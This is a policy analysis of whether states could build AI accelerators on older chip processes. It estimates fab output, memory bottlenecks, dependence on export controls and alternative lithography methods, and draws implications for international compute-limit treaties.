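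Above all, the simulated chip has four stacks of HBM. When the researchers measured BERT, an early language model, on a 12nm Nvidia chip, the chip spent 25% of the training time waiting for memory. If a state had to replace the HBM with memory a sixth as fast, that wait would be six times as long, and training would take 2.25 times as long overall. Generating text would take close to six times as long, because the chip spends nearly all of that time reading memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same die as its H100 but more and faster memory, and it runs a 70-billion-weight model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to the investment firm Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*.

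Advanced packaging matters mainly because HBM needs it. A state that has one without the other gains little.

Old chips need a lot of memory, and even ordinary memory can be hard to get. The 141 M40s that match one H100 carry about 1,700 gigabytes, 21 times as much as the H100. A logic fab can't switch to making memory, because DRAM uses a different process. Buying it has also become harder. According to Epoch AI, HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, and the same companies supply the memory for phones, cars and games consoles, whose prices rose too. Epoch AI quotes a Micron executive who, in December 2025, called the gap between demand and supply the most significant of a 25-year career. A newcomer would have to outbid the AI companies, and a state under sanctions might not be able to buy memory at all.

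An AI system could do without separate memory chips by storing the model's weights on the processors themselves. The first TPU has 28 megabytes of on-die storage, which is much faster than any external memory, and about 2,400 such chips could hold a 70-billion-weight model. The fab could in theory make enough chips each year for 32,000 copies of the model, each serving many users. However, the TPU as Google built it couldn't work this way. A redesigned version would need fast links among thousands of chips, so networking would become the main limit.

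### 90nm and 130nm

Halving a circuit's dimensions fits four times as much circuitry into the same area. By that rule, a 90nm chip has about a tenth of the circuitry of a 28nm chip of the same size, and a 130nm chip has about a twentieth. Older transistors also switch more slowly. One end of each range below assumes that clock speed falls in proportion as feature size grows, and the other assumes that it stays the same. It could stay the same because the TPU's clock was slow even for 2015. The electricity estimates assume that energy per operation rises with feature size and with the square of the voltage, and that voltage rises from 0.9 to 1.2 volts.

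| Process | TPU-type output per year (8-bit H100-equivalents) | M40-type output per year (16-bit H100-equivalents) | Chip power per H100-equivalent: TPU type / M40 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 3.6 million | 210,000 | 1.6 kW / 35 kW |
| 90nm | 110,000–340,000 | 6,000–20,000 | 9 kW / 200 kW |
| 130nm | 36,000–165,000 | 2,000–10,000 | 13 kW / 290 kW |

These figures are for a fab that processes 300mm wafers, 50,000 a month, with the same low defect density. Many fabs this old use 200mm wafers, which would reduce output by about 60%. These old fabs also tend to be small. A 130nm line that processes 5,000 of the smaller wafers a month would make M40-type chips equivalent to between 80 and 370 H100s a year.

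Inference on 90nm chips looks wasteful but possible. Training anything large on 90nm or 130nm chips is close to pointless because of the power required. A run that needs 800 H100s would draw about 160 megawatts at 90nm and 230 megawatts at 130nm for the chips alone.

### How much would be enough

Even the 28nm fab's output would be small compared with the world's total. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that 12 million H100-equivalents made up about 27% of deployed capacity in July 2026, which implies a total of about 44 million. That may be too high, since some of the data centres behind the 12 million were still under construction. A year of the fab's output would be 8% to 18% of these totals if it made TPUs, and 1% or less if it made M40s. In a single quarter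 of 2026, only about 800,000 of Google's current TPUs amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The fab would also fall behind quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for five years, a fab with constant output would end up with about a hundredth of its original share of new capacity. Counting operations probably also overstates the usefulness of old chips, because newer chips have better memory and links as well as faster arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

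Someone who cares about the frontier can therefore reasonably ignore old processes, as AI 2027 does. Its forecast counts only chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,000 and at least 4 per square millimetre of die. The first TPU falls below both thresholds, at 736 and about 2.2, as does the M40, at 224 and about 0.4. Developers also stop using chips for frontier training long before the chips wear out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

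A treaty with a fixed limit on computing power calls for a different standard. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The table shows what that run, and the limits in proposed agreements, would require from M40-type chips running for a year at 40% of their peak speed.

| Training run | H100s | M40-type cards | Power for the cards | Production time at the 28nm fab |
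|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 80 | 11,000 | 3 MW | 3 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 800 | 110,000 | 28 MW | 1.4 days |
| 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4) | 40,000 | 5.6 million | 1.4 GW | 10 weeks |
| 10^27 operations | 80,000 | 11 million | 2.8 GW | 20 weeks |

The last two rows are possible in theory but impractical because of the power demand, hardware failures and networking involved. Even if they worked, they would not keep a state at the frontier for long, because the computing power used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). The first two rows are much more plausible. Researchers already train on clusters of 100,000 chips, and a 28-megawatt data centre is modest. Even with an inexperienced fab's poor yields, making the cards for a training run of 10^25 operations would take only about two weeks. The owner of a 28nm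 fab could therefore easily exceed the stricter proposed limits if it could get the memory.

Inference needs even less, since a state can run a model that someone else has trained. Epoch AI's researchers asked GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, to attack recent versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on six of them for about $1,000 each. At $2.50 an hour, $1,000 would rent an H100 for 400 hours. Matching those 400 hours in memory bandwidth, the tighter limit, would take about 1,600 of the original TPUs running for a day. That many chips fit on 13 wafers.

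Scarcity also makes poor chips more valuable. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, expected chip production to limit the growth of AI computing for at least another year, and noted that older AI chips are scarce too. A state that can buy modern accelerators still has little reason to make 28nm ones, but a state that has lost access to modern accelerators might find 28nm chips valuable for inference, cyberattacks and surveillance, if it could keep its fab running.

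## Dependence on foreign tools and the reach of export controls

A fab keeps buying from its toolmakers for as long as it runs, and the toolmakers' governments can forbid those sales. How much power this gives the governments depends on how long the fab could keep running without new supplies and how far each government's laws extend.

### What a fab needs after its machines arrive

Chemicals and gases run out first. DUV scanners get their light from gas lasers that need regular refills, mostly of neon. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), an anonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, notes that photoresist comes mostly from Japan. Most resists keep for only about six months to a year, so a fab can't store years of supply. Masks last longer, and a fab can keep printing an existing chip with the masks it owns, but every new design needs a new set.

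Parts of chipmaking tools wear out at very different rates. Plasma erodes the rings and linings inside an etching chamber within weeks or months, while a scanner's lenses can last for decades. A fab's technicians can do routine maintenance, but they rely on the toolmaker's engineers for difficult faults and may lack the information to take over that work. According to @lithos_graphein, ASML's immersion scanners generate machine data that the fabs running them cannot see.

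Software gives the toolmaker more direct control. ChinaTalk's *Lithography* explains that much of the improvement in scanners' overlay came from software, so ASML could make an installed scanner less precise by sending it an update. ChinaTalk suggested this as a way for ASML to comply with American rules while keeping its Chinese customers' machines running, but did not report that ASML had done it.

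A fab that can't buy parts can strip some machines to keep others going. If this costs it a share r of its machines each year, then after five years:

share of machines left = (1 − r)^5

The fab would have to lose less than about 13% of its machines a year to keep more than half its output for five years, since 0.87^5 is about 0.5. This limit applies to whichever type of machine runs short soonest, because every wafer needs every type. A large fab has more machines to strip for parts, while a small one might own only one machine of some type and would stop when it broke.

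There is little public evidence on how high r would be, and the known cases differ. In October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory start-up, on its Entity List of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and work at the new fab largely stopped within months. YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, lost its American engineers in 2022, but it already had a working process and kept producing. When Japan tightened its licensing of resist and hydrogen fluoride for South Korea in 2019, Korean fabs kept running by using stocks, other suppliers and the licences Japan did grant. A cut-off therefore seems to do most harm to a fab that does not yet have a working process. But none of these three cut-offs was complete, and Russia's fabs, which lost allied support in 2022, run much older processes.

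Ending the servicing of chipmaking machines in China might have been a fuller test of dependence on foreign tools. Fortune (2024) reported that the United States was pressing the Netherlands to stop the servicing, and Data Center Dynamics reported a Dutch plan to let ASML's servicing licences lapse at the end of 2024. But in November 2026 politicians were still arguing over whether to end it.

Old scanners can last. ASML says that about 95% of its PAS 5500 machines, a series that dates from the early 1990s, are still in use, or some 1,800 machines. But ASML credits refurbishment for this, and it typically refurbishes 20 to 25 of them a year. The series also suits processes of about 90nm and older, whereas a 28nm fab needs more complex immersion scanners.

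### How American law applies to a foreign fab

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American controls on technology exports. American goods remain under its rules after they leave the country, so a foreign fab may need a licence to resell an American etching machine. A foreign-made machine also falls under the rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.

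The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods with no American parts at all. Hamamoto (2026), in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, counts 11 versions of it in force or on the books in October 2026. Most work in three steps:

1. **Production.** The item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant where the plant itself or a "major component" of it is such a product.
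2. **Destination or customer.** The item must be going to a listed country, or a listed organisation must be involved in the deal.
3. **Knowledge.** The seller must know this or have reason to know it.

The production test is easy to meet. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one qualifying machine can be enough. Even a Japanese machine qualifies if its maker built it from the specified American technology.

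A locally owned fab in Malaysia that used American etching machines to make AI accelerators would need an American licence to sell to some buyers but not to others.

| Buyer | American licence needed, as enforced in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company with no restricted owner or partner | No |
| A Huawei company on the Entity List, even inside Malaysia | Yes, for any chip |
| A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia | Yes, if the chip exceeds set performance thresholds |
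| A data centre in Saudi Arabia | Yes, if the chip exceeds the thresholds |
| A buyer in Russia | Yes, for almost any chip |

Chips made on old processes may fall below the thresholds in the American chip rule, the lowest of which is a total processing performance of 1,600. Google's first TPU and Nvidia's Tesla M40 both have less than half of that, so a fab making similar 28nm chips could sell them to a Saudi data centre without an American licence. Only the rules on Russia and on listed organisations would still apply.

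The United States has enforced the rule against goods far less sensitive than AI chips. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion. Hamamoto reports that the drives came under American law because of the equipment in the overseas plant that made them.

These controls restrict who else can have the fab's chips but do little to stop the fab's own country from using them. To prevent that, the US government would have to cut off the fab's supplies, most obviously by putting it on the Entity List. Suppliers would then need a licence to send it American machines, parts or software.

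The United States can also restrict foreign-made machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. A single control chip can bring a whole machine under American law if the chip came from a plant that meets the rule's production test. Few modern machines could avoid this. But the United States exempts companies from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, when they ship from their home country. It could legally control what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell, but for now it leaves most of that to the Dutch and Japanese governments.

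A separate rule limits what Americans can do, even with entirely foreign equipment. The August 2026 text of the eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires them to get a licence to supply or service equipment for certain advanced fabs in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo. That covers China and Russia but not India or the Gulf states. The servicing limits do not apply to a fab known to make nothing more advanced than 28nm, or to an American engineer who works for a Dutch or Japanese company. The Bureau can widen the rule quickly if it sees a possible link to weapons or military intelligence. It can notify people orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

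### Dutch and Japanese licences

Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring licences to export its more advanced immersion scanners that September, and extended the requirement to older immersion models a year later. Both countries' rules cover types of machine, so they apply to sales well beyond China. A fab in India or the Gulf would need Dutch permission for any immersion scanner, and in practice every 28nm line needs one. The Dutch government could refuse or attach conditions. ASML has agreed to supply Tata's fab in India, but it would still need the licences.

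The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan copy American curbs on chipmaking equipment for China or face American controls on their own machines, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). It would also end repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese fabs. The bill had not become law as of December 1, according to Engineers Online's *Amerikaanse chipwet kan doorwerken in ASML-toeleverketen* (2026).

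### What followed the AI diffusion rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. As of early October 2026, Hamamoto had found neither a formal repeal nor a new rule, and the old text was still in the regulations. The Commerce Department drafted a rule requiring permits for AI chip exports worldwide but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

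The United States again applies different export rules to different countries. It enforces the licence requirement for advanced AI chips in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for close partners. Companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau need licences wherever they operate, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026, according to Mondaq. For China, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the H200 class.

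In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made the biggest change for a possible newcomer by moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5, the group for close partners. The UAE government and approved companies can now get some sensitive goods without individual licences, including items useful in chip packaging, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. India has been in A:5 since 2018. The July rule left Qatar and Saudi Arabia in D:4, where they have long been.

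### Wassenaar and Pax Silica

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary export control group of 42 states, founded in 1996. Its members agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods, including some chipmaking equipment, and each makes its own licensing decisions. Changes to the list need consensus, which lets Russia block them as a member, so the allies have put their newer chip controls into national law instead.

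Pax Silica is an American-led grouping meant to secure the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). In November 2026 ten countries, including India, Qatar and the UAE, signed a further San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Saudi Arabia has not joined Pax Silica. An American official said in January that he had held first talks with Riyadh, but noted that the two countries already had their own AI deal, according to Gulf News' *Major move*.

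| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Pax Silica declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member since 2017 | Signed February 2026 | Signed |
| UAE | Not a member | Signed January 2026 | Signed |
| Qatar | Not a member | Signed January 2026 | Signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Not a member | Not signed | Not signed |

Pax Silica gives the allies little legal power over its members. The declaration is non-binding, and its signatories say only that they "understand the importance of cooperation" on enforcing their policies, according to a copy on a Lithuanian government site. They also promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that this promise came with no licensing requirements. The San Francisco Declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar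 Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Neither the Netherlands, which has the main scanner maker, nor Taiwan, which has the main foundry, signed it.

Membership probably matters more as something a state could lose. A state that expects easier access to machines and chips has a reason not to alarm the countries that supply them.

### How strong the allies' hold is

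Allied governments arguably control any fab built with allied tools, because it can't run for long without parts, service and materials, most of which come from a few companies. Those companies' governments can forbid the sales, and the threat of a ban may be enough to make the host state accept limits on what the fab produces. If this is right, no such fab can provide an independent supply of chips, whoever owns it.

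One objection is that machines already delivered keep working. @lithos_graphein argues that a servicing ban would even backfire in China, where an estimated 350 immersion scanners worth over $25 billion operate. If ASML stopped servicing them, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the work, disassemble the machines and collect the data they generate, and so learn to build its own. On this view, the allies gain more from threatening to withdraw servicing than from doing so.

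The argument is plausible but untested, and it applies poorly to states other than China. China has its own toolmakers and hundreds of lithography scanners for them to study, whereas a country with one new fab might have a few dozen scanners at most and nobody at home who could copy them. Its best hope would be to get parts and engineers from China.

Timing is a bigger problem for the allies. An embargo that took a year to reduce output would come far too late to prevent a training run of 10^25 operations, since a large, well-run 28nm fab could make enough chips for it in under two days. An embargo works best against a state that wants a large supply of chips and needs to keep renewing it.

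The allies also disagree with one another. The Dutch government has called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Faisal puts China's share of ASML's expected 2026 revenue at roughly 20%, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk.

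A newcomer would be a much smaller customer than China, so the commercial reasons to resist a cut-off would be weaker. The allies would not need to agree on everything, because a fab needs every type of machine. Japan could do great damage by withholding resist and track parts, and the Netherlands could do so by withholding scanner parts. The United States has less power on its own because Japanese companies also make etching and deposition machines, though it would have more if it ended the exemptions and applied its rules to those companies too. Willingness to act may be the harder question, since the United States has just upgraded the UAE's status and counts India as a partner. It would probably want clear evidence of a threat before shutting down a fab in either country.

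Enforcement also has gaps. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over machines it had sent to South Korea for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List. American prosecutors said in December 2025 that they had disrupted a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips. Companies on the Entity List can also avoid its restrictions by using subsidiaries, because the United States has suspended a rule that would have covered companies at least half owned by listed ones. It says the suspension will last until January 10, 2027.

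Export controls are harder to evade for lithography scanners than for chips, because a scanner is enormous and needs specialists to install it, while a smuggler can carry accelerators in a suitcase. Spare parts and chemicals are easier to smuggle than scanners but harder than chips. A sanctioned fab could probably get some of both through middlemen, but the higher prices and delays would reduce its output, though not necessarily stop production.

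Controlling the supply of chipmaking tools also gives the allies little information about what a fab makes. ASML knows how many scanners it has sold to each customer, but a scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask, and a fab can switch a 28nm line from car chips to AI chips without buying another scanner. The UAE has proposed a system to verify the location and use of advanced American AI chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). As described, the system would not cover chips the UAE made in its own fab.

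Allied governments could get better information by making parts and service conditional on inspections. They would have to do this before any cut-off, because a cut-off would remove both the toolmakers' engineers, who regularly visit the fab, and the main thing the governments could offer in return for letting inspectors in.

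## Whether chipmaking tools could come from outside the allied countries

A fab that lost its allied suppliers could keep running if someone else sold it machines, parts and service. China is the most likely seller, since no other country outside the allied jurisdictions has companies involved in so many steps of chipmaking. A state might also hope to print chips without an ordinary lithography scanner, or to use AI to work out what the toolmakers took decades to learn.

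### China's lithography machines

Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, has begun mass-producing immersion DUV scanners, according to an unnamed source quoted by Reuters in July 2026 (Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The reported volumes are small. A day earlier, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry. By comparison, ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

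The source told Reuters that the new machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts wrote that a handful of scanners proves little, because chipmakers need good yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Tom's Hardware later reported that the first buyers will use the machines to validate production lines, not for volume output. Chinese fabs have been wary of domestic scanners before. SMEE, the country's oldest scanner maker, built a prototype of a 90nm machine in 2011 but has sold almost none.

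A month before the Reuters story, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, estimated when Chinese scanners would support large-scale 7nm production. Its paper *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* matches China's 2025 prototype with ASML's 2007 machines. ASML had a scanner capable of 7nm work eight years later, and TSMC was selling 7nm chips three years after that. At the same pace, China would get there between 2033 and 2036. A second method, based on when each country's industry started, gives 2032 to 2038. For EUV, where China has a prototype, the two methods give dates from 2037 to 2044.

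ASML's history alone is weak evidence of how quickly China could develop its own machines. China can avoid ASML's failed approaches, hire its former engineers and take its machines apart, but China's suppliers of optics and materials are weaker than ASML's were. For other states, 7nm is probably the wrong target. The forecasters think the machine that China hoped to mass-produce in 2027 would resemble a 2009 ASML model that could handle 28nm. If so, China could have a usable 28nm scanner several years before it has a good 7nm one.

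A newcomer wouldn't need many of them:

scanners needed = wafers per month × immersion exposures per wafer / exposures per scanner per month

If a 28nm process needs 12 immersion exposures per wafer and a mediocre scanner averages 100 wafers an hour around the clock, each scanner can make 72,000 exposures a month. A fab the size of Tata's, at 50,000 wafers a month, would need eight or nine immersion scanners, less than half of China's planned output for 2027. A line of 5,000 wafers a month would need one. Both assumptions are rough, but it seems clear that China could equip a foreign fab long before it builds as many scanners as ASML.

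Chinese suppliers' progress in the rest of the fab is uneven. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have sold well as export controls pushed Chinese fabs towards them, and one of them, AMEC, has sold etching machines to TSMC. Chinese producers are much weaker in photoresist, and the AI Futures Project puts their share below 1% for the resists that DUV machines use. Some critical parts of the new scanners also still come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware. A fab that used only Chinese machines would therefore still be indirectly exposed to a Japanese embargo.

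### What China sells abroad

Finished accelerators are the best-documented Chinese offer to other states, but most known cases are still negotiations. Malaysia is considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) government AI project managed by the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia (Telecompaper, *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). In early September 2026, Malaysia had announced no decision and the number of chips was unclear (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). If it chose the Ascend, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. Huawei is also bidding to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, and American officials have been working on a rival bid (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи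 Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*).

Russia needs Chinese chips more than either does and has had trouble getting them. German Gref, the head of Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the country's most advanced chips. A person familiar with the talks called them inconclusive, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Russian companies have bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, despite sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*.

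American policy may be creating customers for Huawei, because a government that can't get Nvidia chips on acceptable terms has an obvious reason to buy from Huawei instead. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to stop Chinese developers from using data centres there remotely (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia then stopped shipping chips to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

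A state could also design its own accelerator and pay SMIC to make it. SMIC has long made chips for foreign customers, but its 7nm capacity is small, and the state would have to compete with Huawei for it.

### Why Beijing might sell, and why it might not

Exporting tools would bring China revenue and lasting influence over the buyer, and would make the buyer less vulnerable to American threats to withhold tools. Toolmakers also improve their machines by learning from the wafers that customers process, so Chinese toolmakers would gain something from supplying another fab, though they would learn little from an inexperienced customer.

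But China is short of nearly everything it would be selling, and SMIC or CXMT could have used any scanner it sent abroad. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, judges that China cannot make logic or memory chips at the quality and volume it needs. Making 7nm chips without EUV takes especially many scanners. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which such a process needs about 19 multiple-patterning masks for the transistors and lowest wiring, against about 10 for one that uses EUV. The same article gives SMIC's defect density at 7nm as about 0.14, twice TSMC's on comparable processes. If that figure is per square centimetre, the simple defect formula gives a yield of 39% for SMIC and 63% for TSMC on a die the size of the 910C's.

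Potential buyers of Chinese tools also have reasons to hesitate. Kazakhstan is the only country to have joined both an American-led AI initiative and a Chinese-led rival, and Washington is signalling that Kazakhstan may have to choose between them, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. The UAE and India would risk much more by buying Chinese tools. If a Chinese toolmaker supplied Russia, Japan would also have a reason to withhold the Japanese parts still used in that company's scanners.

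Beijing seems more likely to export chips than the machines to make them. Chips become outdated within a few years, so customers return to buy more, whereas a customer with its own fab could become a competitor. Beijing might become more willing to export the machines in the 2030s if Chinese toolmakers outgrow their home market, as Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars have.

If China did sell a complete fab, and had replaced the Japanese parts and resist, the buyer would depend on Beijing instead of the allies. Beijing could cut off supplies more easily than the allies, who disagree with one another, because it doesn't have to consult anyone. China used this kind of power in October 2025, when it blocked exports from the chipmaker Nexperia's plant in China after the Dutch government took control of the company from its Chinese owner. Carmakers ran short of simple chips within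 weeks.

If China joined a treaty, it could open its toolmakers' sales records and cut off any customer that refused inspectors. If it stayed out, Huawei's own chip output would be a bigger problem for the other parties than any fab China had equipped abroad.

### Stamping the pattern

Nanoimprint lithography works like a rubber stamp. The machine places droplets of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a quartz template carved with the pattern onto them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light, and lifts the template away. It needs no projection lens, which is among the hardest parts of a scanner to copy. When Canon, the Japanese camera and scanner maker, put its machine on sale in 2023, it gave a minimum line width of 14nm, compared with about 38nm for an immersion scanner in one exposure. Canon's engineers have reported very roughly 100 wafers an hour from a machine with four stamping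 stations. Canon's newest 248nm scanner exposes 400 an hour with an overlay of 4nm, according to 辛 (2026), in *佳能发售KrF半导体光刻机“FPA-6400ES6a*.

Because the template touches the wafer, a speck of dust caught between them can damage the template, which will then print the same flaw into chip after chip. Pressing also distorts the pattern slightly, which makes it harder to align one layer with the next. The template is the same size as the finished pattern, so its maker has to draw much finer features than on a photomask, whose pattern the scanner shrinks. Memory chips can tolerate some defects because they have spare cells to replace bad ones, but logic chips have less spare circuitry.

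Adoption of nanoimprint has been slow. Canon shipped its first machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, in September 2024, according to 3DTested. Two years later the Japanese business magazine FACTA still called nanoimprint the test of whether Canon could reach its growth targets (*絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン*, 2026). In November 2026 Canon announced its first new dry 193nm scanner in 24 years (辛, *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品*, 2026). Canon still sells the imprint machine, but it evidently still sees a market for conventional optics.

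The Wassenaar list already covers imprint tools that can make features of 45nm or less, which would include Canon's machine. A state that Japan wouldn't supply might turn to Prinano, a Chinese nanoimprint start-up. Prinano says it can make optical chips on 200mm wafers without DUV and at a 90% lower cost (Uko, 2026, *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). Optical chips, which guide light instead of switching current, usually have far fewer layers to align than a processor. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) notes a debate over the method's value for mass production, yield and other kinds of chip.

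### X-rays

X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, so by the Rayleigh criterion they could print finer features. Substrate, an American start-up, plans to produce the X-rays with a particle accelerator. The machine accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets, which make them wiggle and give off bright X-ray pulses. Mirrors direct the pulses to the wafer. The accelerator would be tens of metres long, according to the investment research site Sacra.

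Substrate says its prototype has printed contacts 12nm across, and connections between layers with their centres 30nm apart, according to the trade magazine Bits&Chips. That would be about as fine as a standard EUV scanner can print. The company also says its speed will be competitive with EUV, but it has not published a figure for wafers per hour. Tom's Hardware noted that Substrate's description never mentions a mask, and speculated that the machine would be orders of magnitude too slow for mass production if the beam has to draw each pattern directly. In *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, Hutcheson (2025) was openly incredulous at the press attention given to a company with $100 million in funding and no product for sale.

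The history of X-ray lithography also gives reason for doubt. IBM, Motorola and others spent heavily on it in the 1980s and 1990s and gave up. They struggled to make stable masks from materials such as gold and to produce X-rays consistently, and the electrons that X-rays knock loose inside the resist blurred the pattern (Xpert.Digital). Shorter wavelengths also make the exposure more uneven, because each photon carries more energy and a given dose contains fewer of them. At a wavelength of 4nm, for example, there would be 3.4 times fewer photons than with EUV, and small features would vary more from one to the next.

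Substrate intends to build its own fabs, according to heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*, so even if it succeeds, there may be no machine for another country to buy. Its American rivals don't look more helpful. xLight wants to feed EUV light from an accelerator into ASML's scanners, which would leave customers as dependent on ASML as before. Inversion Semiconductor, which won an award from the US Department of Energy in 2026, says it is years from a test machine, and its laser alone is about 30 metres long, according to 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026).

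### Drawing with electrons

The electron beams that draw photomasks can also write features finer than 10nm straight onto a wafer. A simple formula shows why this is so slow:

writing time = dose × area drawn / beam current

Suppose the resist needs a dose of 30 microcoulombs of electric charge per square centimetre, the pattern covers half of a 300mm wafer, and the beam carries 10 nanoamps, which are plausible values for fine work. Drawing one layer then takes about 12 days, while a Canon scanner exposes a layer in nine seconds.

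A stronger beam would be faster, but electrons repel one another, so crowding more of them into a beam blurs it. Designers instead use many beams at once. Mapper, a Dutch company, spent years on a machine with thousands of beams and went bankrupt in 2018. A Russian team hopes to cut the time to pattern a wafer from two weeks to five minutes but has not built a full machine, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*.

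With the values above, drawing a layer in five minutes would take about 3,500 beams, all working and aligned. That would still be over 30 times slower than the scanner, too slow to compete with TSMC. But the speed would matter a great deal for a treaty, because a single beam would take 12 days a layer. The 110,000 M40-type cards for a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 2,200 wafers from a well-run 28nm line. If electron beams drew only the 12 finest layers, one machine at five minutes a layer could draw them on all those wafers in about three months, compared with about 900 years for a single beam.

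Multi-beam writing deserves more attention from treaty designers than its commercial record suggests. It suits a small producer, who would save the cost of masks and have less need for speed. Its success would also be the hardest to notice from outside, because the maker would order no scanners or photomasks.

None of these methods replaces the etching, deposition, polishing and inspection tools that allied firms dominate. Even with a perfect electron-beam writer, a state without etching tools could form very fine patterns in resist but could not etch them into the chip. Imprint reduces the need for Japanese resist tracks, because the machine applies its own resist, which doesn't need developing, but it adds an etching step to clear the thin layer left under the stamp. Memory remains a separate problem.

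### What AI could speed up

Much of the allies' advantage is knowledge, and AI may soon be able to supply a lot of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a large, deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at almost every task before 2028. If that happens, a new fab could use AI as expert process engineers from the day it opens.

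Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also expect AI to improve quickly. But they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that the pace of adaptation will mostly determine how fast AI changes the world. They also see AI advancing faster on tasks whose results are easy to verify than on open-ended ones.

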